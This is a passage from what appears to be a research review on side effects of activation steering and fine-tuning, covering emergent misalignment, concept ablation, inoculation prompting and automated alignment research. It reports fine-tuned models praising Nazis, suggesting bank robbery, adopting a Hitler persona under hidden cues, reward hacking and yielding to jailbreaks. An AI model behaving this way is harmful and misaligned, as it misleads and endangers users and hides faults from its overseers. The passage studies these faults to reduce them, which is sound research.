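Flattery would be harder to gate than dangerous requests. Users with good and bad plans for a coffee cart may write almost identical messages, so the gate would have to depend on the model's internal assessment of the plan. It would also have to leave steering off when a user gives the model a good reason to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes changing an answer for a good reason from yielding without support, and warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage the model's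 ability to do the former.

### Forecasting side effects

Developers can't test every behavior after every change, so it would help to know in advance which ones to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a table of how steering one behavior affects others, using 67 behaviors in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each behavior at five strengths, had another model score the results from 1 to 4, and fitted a straight line for each pair of behaviors. In each model, between 47 and 52 behaviors responded reliably enough to steer.

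Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so these effects came from systematic links between the vectors and the behaviors, not just from general disruption.

Many of the side effects reflected a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table. For example, a vector that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it explain more. Side effects like this matter less than a loss of skill, because a developer can often ask for a shorter answer. But about half of the significant effects changed little after the researchers removed this pattern.

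The effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry, because cos(v, w) always equals cos(w, v). It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%.

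Ong and colleagues therefore trained a forecasting method on ordinary, unsteered text. A matrix W predicts how activations in the steered layer affect a later layer, and a probe r_j recognizes behavior j in that later layer. The forecast for steering along v_i is

(W v_i) · r_j.

A positive value predicts that behavior j will become stronger. Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method was less useful for predicting size. How strongly the same behavior had responded to other vectors was a better predictor, but a developer can learn that only by steering.

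The forecasts are good enough to help decide what to test but not to replace testing. The measurements also depend on a model's judgments. A second model's judgments closely matched the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering for only 4 of 15 headline behaviors.

### Removing a vector's safety cost

Sometimes developers can repair a vector instead of weakening or gating it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness. These vectors can also make models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. Li and Kasneci projected a single direction, r, out of each vector (a rank-one correction). Removing the direction already known to control refusal helped only a little, so they instead trained r to restore refusals of harmful requests. They also required the corrected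 vector to keep its intended effect and not to raise refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over three steered traits and seven kinds of prompt, most of them attacks.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
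| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on average. They also worked against three kinds of attack that the researchers hadn't used in training. The refusal rate on harmless prompts was at most 3.2 percentage points higher than the unsteered model's, even on prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

Most of the loss in safety was therefore avoidable, but the correction needed careful limits. In one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points when training omitted the limit on them and by 50 when it omitted both limits. Removing two directions from a Qwen vector instead of one improved safety slightly but reduced the intended effect by more than half. The corrected Qwen models were also safer than the unsteered ones, so the correction partly turned the vectors into a defense against attacks.

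### Badly made vectors and shared machinery

A vector can have side effects if the examples used to build it differ in more ways than the developer intended. If most of the flattering examples were about poetry and most of the frank ones about tax, the vector would partly represent poetry. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test of this. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The problem was in the vector, and nothing suggests that the model needed the topic to produce the target behavior.

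*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve a model's judgment of whether one statement follows from another. If the model's mistakes are mostly on one answer, the vector may simply make the model prefer a particular answer.

Other vectors contain a part that does damage but contributes little. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) splits a truthfulness vector in Llama 3.1 8B into two parts. One part raised the truthfulness score by only 1.7 points but accounted for 63% of the loss in usefulness. A developer who measured only the whole vector would greatly overestimate how much usefulness the model must lose to become more truthful.

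Comparing a vector with random directions doesn't rule out these problems. Random directions do almost nothing, so even a vector that mostly represents poetry would outperform them. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends stricter comparisons, including one with directions that disturb unrelated text as much as the vector does.

Some side effects remain after such repairs. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering with one behavior's vector still produced a second behavior, at rates of up to 80%, after the part of the vector that lay along the second behavior's direction was removed. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for five traits, such as autonomy and persistence, affected each other's behavior although no two had a cosine similarity above 0.086. This would be expected if separate directions feed the same later machinery.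 The link can also be weak. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness.

To tell the two causes apart, a developer can rebuild the vector from more varied examples and check whether the damage comes from a part of it that can be removed. If a skill still declines in proportion to the effect on the fault, shared machinery becomes the more likely explanation. Failing to repair the vector is weaker evidence than succeeding, because a better method might still work.

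Sycophancy and warmth are hard to separate in practice. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to do so by making their vectors perpendicular. This made the traits easier to distinguish, but hardly any of the examples were warm without being sycophantic, apparently because some texts written to show one trait also showed the other. Developers need many warm replies that tell users they are wrong before they can know whether the link between the traits comes from the model or from the examples.

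## Fine-tuning: learning the skill without the fault

Fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model's weights, whereas steering stops when a developer turns it off. Fine-tuning can also change behaviors other than the one being trained. For example, training models to be warm also made them less accurate. Several recent methods try to let a model learn a skill from its training data without also learning a fault that comes with it.

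### Why one lesson changes several behaviors

Each step of training moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction that most reduces the loss L on the training examples:

Δθ = −η ∇L,

where η sets the size of the step and ∇L is the gradient, which lists how the loss responds to each weight. Let B be the strength of some other behavior, such as deception. The same step changes B by approximately

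ΔB = −η (∇L · ∇B).

The other behavior, B, stays the same only if the two gradients are at right angles. If B and the lesson depend on some of the same weights, B will usually change, even if no training example involves it.

Training may not make the narrowest change that would teach a behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose the score that a model gives to insecure code is n + 2p, where n is a habit confined to programming and p is a general tendency to be malicious. Both start at 0, and training raises the score to 1. It could do this with n = 1 and p = 0, but p affects the score twice as strongly, so gradient descent changes p twice as fast and stops at n = 0.2 and p = 0.4. The increase in general maliciousness then accounts for 0.8 of the score.

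### Emergent misalignment

Something similar happens in real models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment that first revealed emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the example answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterward, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Training on secure code for the same kind of request didn't have this effect.

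*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training strengthens a representation the model already has.

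"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a search for features that control misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the bad advice and the broader misalignment share machinery, and that much of this machinery existed before the fine-tuning.

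Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the questions used to test for misalignment. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that even quite different kinds of training can move a model in overlapping directions.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similar rapid recovery resulted largely from differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. The size of the effect therefore depends on seemingly irrelevant details of the data.

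### Does the fault get machinery of its own?

An exploratory experiment in 2026 examined this in a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. It used a technique from research on "function vectors", which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find the parts that carry out a task. In this experiment, activations were copied from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both read the same question. A search through 1,008 parts of the network selected 17 attention heads. The table shows how another model judged the answers to 36 questions without knowing which version gave each answer. The remaining answers were borderline.

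| Version | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, activations of 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 18 |

The reverse operation mostly failed. Adding the bad-advice direction to the original model lowered safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but adding a random direction of the same size also lowered them to 12. The parts that fine-tuning changed most were also not the ones that most affected the advice. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning rearranged machinery the model already had, so there was no compact new part to transplant.

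That explanation fits the toxic persona feature, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiment used one training run per model and very few questions, and the single direction could have failed to transplant the fault because it was badly chosen. Copying activations from a healthy model could restore healthy answers whether or not the fault had its own machinery. The fine-tuning also taught no useful skill, so the experiment couldn't show whether the repair would preserve one.

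### Blocking a concept during training

Orgad and colleagues limited the spread of bad advice by deleting weights before fine-tuning. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead blocks certain directions in the model's activations during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and find the main directions in which its activations differ from the original's. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidate directions instead. Researchers read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and pick out the directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as violence or crime.

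These directions become the columns of a matrix V, at right angles to each other and of length 1. The researchers then fine-tune a new copy of the model, replacing each activation h in the chosen layers with

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

The projection blocks the concepts both when the model computes an answer and when training computes the gradients. After training, the model runs without the projection. In the invented example, blocking p would make the model learn the whole lesson through n alone, so training would end at n = 1 and p = 0.

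The researchers tested CAFT on insecure code, which stands in for the skill a developer wants to teach. CAFT reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote as much insecure code, so CAFT didn't simply make the models learn less. Directions that the researchers chose by reading also worked better than random ones.

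In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the right pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. After ordinary fine-tuning on this false cue, the model gave wrong answers on new sentences that reversed the stereotype. In this test and a similar one, blocking the cue raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

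CAFT failed when the model had to distinguish questions about subject-verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers had trouble finding separate features for such closely related ideas. Many faults and skills are at least as closely related. The method also blocks a concept without specifying what the model should learn instead, so the model may learn another unwanted solution or represent the blocked concept in directions that the projection misses.

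### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting changes only the training text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when the model is used.

In a simple demonstration, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on solutions to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always respond in Spanish", the model later answered in capitalized English 35% of the time under one neutral prompt and 75% under another. When the training prompt instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 100% and 96% of the time under the same two prompts. The training data contained neither combination.

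The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training minimizes

−log P(response | prompt),

so if an instruction raises the probability of a response from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7 before the weights have changed at all. There is much less pressure to make the trait part of the model's general behavior. Controls support this account. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not flaws in it had no effect on emergent misalignment, although its wording was close to one that worked.

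Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks and odd tastes in art. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, so they had learned the narrow behavior. On two tests of knowledge, they did about as well as models fine-tuned without the instruction. Both groups scored somewhat below the original model, which suggests that the narrow training data caused the loss and that inoculation didn't add to it.

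Inoculation sometimes weakens the wanted trait too. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the tendency to write in capital letters. Still, the method has been used beyond small experiments. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for its own models, where it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%.

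### Cues that bring the fault back

An inoculated model may have learned to be malicious only when the prompt calls for it. This is an unplanned form of context gating, and the wrong prompts can trigger the malicious behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found misalignment in 1.2% of an inoculated Qwen model's answers without a special prompt, and in 48.1% when they restored the instruction to be malicious.

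Harmless prompts can have the same effect. When Dubiński and colleagues told an inoculated GPT-4.1 that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers, though the original model did not. In another test, they trained a model on data containing facts from Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts with a certain format. Inoculation reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised it to nearly 100%. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character made the model give its name as Hitler again.

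Other remedies can hide a fault in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for an answer in a code-like format, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. It worked better to train on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, which left a rate of 0.41% when the prompt asked for the code-like format. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported may therefore look less complete in a test with similar cues.

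Similarity in wording between prompts is an imperfect guide to which ones are risky. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar a model's activations under many prompts were to its average activations during inoculated training. In the smaller of two Qwen models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity in meaning. Developers could use activation similarity to choose prompts for testing, although the correlation doesn't show that similar activations cause the fault to return.

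The training data also affect how easily the fault returns. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies. When GPT-4.1 had written the training responses itself under the inoculation prompt, that prompt later produced misalignment in about 12% of answers. When the responses came from another model, the rate was about 22%, and related harmless prompts also brought the fault back. Including reasoning in the examples helped too, but neither change solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token instead of the ordinary instruction, at an earlier stage of training, and finds the same weakness. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair, in which the inoculated model is trained to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

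### Supplying the fault as a vector

Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait through the activations instead of the prompt. The developer computes a persona vector v, which is a steering vector for a character trait. During fine-tuning, every activation h in one layer becomes

h′ = h + c · v,

where c sets the strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this relieves the model of the need to move in that direction to fit the data. The developer removes the vector when training ends. Ordinary steering against a trait subtracts the vector in use, whereas preventative steering adds it in training.

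A reader of the CAFT post noticed that blocking a concept and adding it have surprisingly similar results. In both cases, strengthening the concept during training does little to improve the model's fit to the data, because CAFT makes the concept useless for that purpose and preventative steering has already supplied it.

The developers of preventative steering recommended it because it preserved general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved safety. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait score from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait score after training with the strongest steering (c = 3), and how often the model complied with harmful requests without and with steering.

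| Model | Sycophancy score | Harmful requests, sycophancy training | Hallucination score | Harmful requests, hallucination training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Only the Llama model's sycophancy fell to a low level. The hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucinated answers seems to have reduced refusals by itself, and the vector may have prevented some of that damage. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength varied, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed these effects.

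Each result comes from a single training run. The tests also didn't include a skill that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so they show that the fault decreased partially, but not how much less the model would learn as a result.

### The trade-off between the methods

Riché and colleagues compared the methods directly, using training data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as speaking French and being misaligned. Their nine tests covered five families of models. They added their own method, the inoculation adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained to produce the fault. The developer keeps the adapter attached and frozen while the model learns from the mixed data, then discards it.

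In general, the methods that suppressed the fault more also kept less of the wanted trait. The plain adapter suppressed faults strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Versions that could partly switch off the adapter kept more of the trait but suppressed faults less. CAFT did worse than these methods on average, and a penalty for moving away from the original model did worst. The uncertainty was large and the results varied a lot between tests, so this isn't a reliable ranking.

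The invented example suggests one reason for the trade-off. If a developer adds 0.25 to p during training, the model needs to learn only half as much, and it ends at n = 0.1 and p = 0.2. This halves the malice it keeps, but also halves its score for insecure code. Supplying a fault during training therefore weakens the skill if the fault already contributes to it.

Adapters also produced the clearest case of a model learning the skill without the fault. Riché and colleagues trained models on French text written in a cipher that the models couldn't use before. Models trained with an adapter for the cipher learned to speak French, although they never saw an ordinary French word in training, and they didn't reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed here because a prompt can't bring out an ability the model doesn't have. In three tests for unexpected cues that bring back the fault,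 the plain adapter also left none, whereas inoculation prompting left many.

However, a cipher and a language are easy to tell apart. Warmth and sycophancy would be much closer, and none of the nine tests involved teaching a model to be warm while making it less sycophantic.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the skill a model loses to a safety training method as a whole. The loss can be small. For example, preference training against toxicity and abstention training both left average ability scores almost unchanged, but those scores mostly measured skills that have little to do with the fault.

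Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to counter ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and training was limited to about half an hour per method on one processor. The agents weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or on the outputs of a stronger model.

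For each of the three to five benchmarks for a fault, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas, although the researchers couldn't revise those ideas after seeing results. The faults didn't disappear, however, and in comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

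To protect other skills, the researchers tested every model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule allows large losses. With 200 questions and a score of about 70%, each interval extends about 6 points in either direction, so a method could lower a score by about 12 points and still pass.

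The losses were mostly in following instructions. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores for seven, but mathematics fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Instruction following fell for all ten, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. Any one of these drops could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain all ten, although the tests used the same prompts and only five original models.

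### Shared machinery or poor training

Some of this loss could come from shared machinery. To resist prompt injection, a model has to ignore instructions hidden in a document, and to resist a jailbreak, it has to refuse a request it would otherwise carry out. Learning either could easily weaken its general tendency to follow instructions. That explanation works less well for hallucination and deception, where the drops were about as large.

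How the agents were scored could also explain much of the loss. They got no credit for preserving more skill than the rule required, so a method that reduced a fault slightly more but lost 10 points in instruction following would score higher than one that lost nothing. The measured loss is therefore an upper limit on how much skill must be lost to reduce these faults by a similar amount.

Poor training data can add to the tax by pulling a model far from its usual behavior. According to a summary of recent research that one of the agents added to a shared library, models forget less when they train on their own responses, with the original model as the teacher. Three-quarters of the agents' methods already used the model's own outputs, so that alone evidently doesn't prevent the loss. The summary also recommends adding more ordinary examples to the training, to keep the model close to its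 original behavior on them.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. About 2,400 training examples brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The score measures only faults, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced the model's reasoning ability.

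The three skill tests also leave out the skills closest to each fault, such as agreeing with users who are right. To find out how much of the skill loss comes from shared machinery, researchers could repeat the best method for each fault with examples of the closest skill mixed in. If the skill recovered and the fault stayed rare, the original training caused the loss. If the fault returned with the skill no matter how many examples they used, shared machinery would be the more likely cause.
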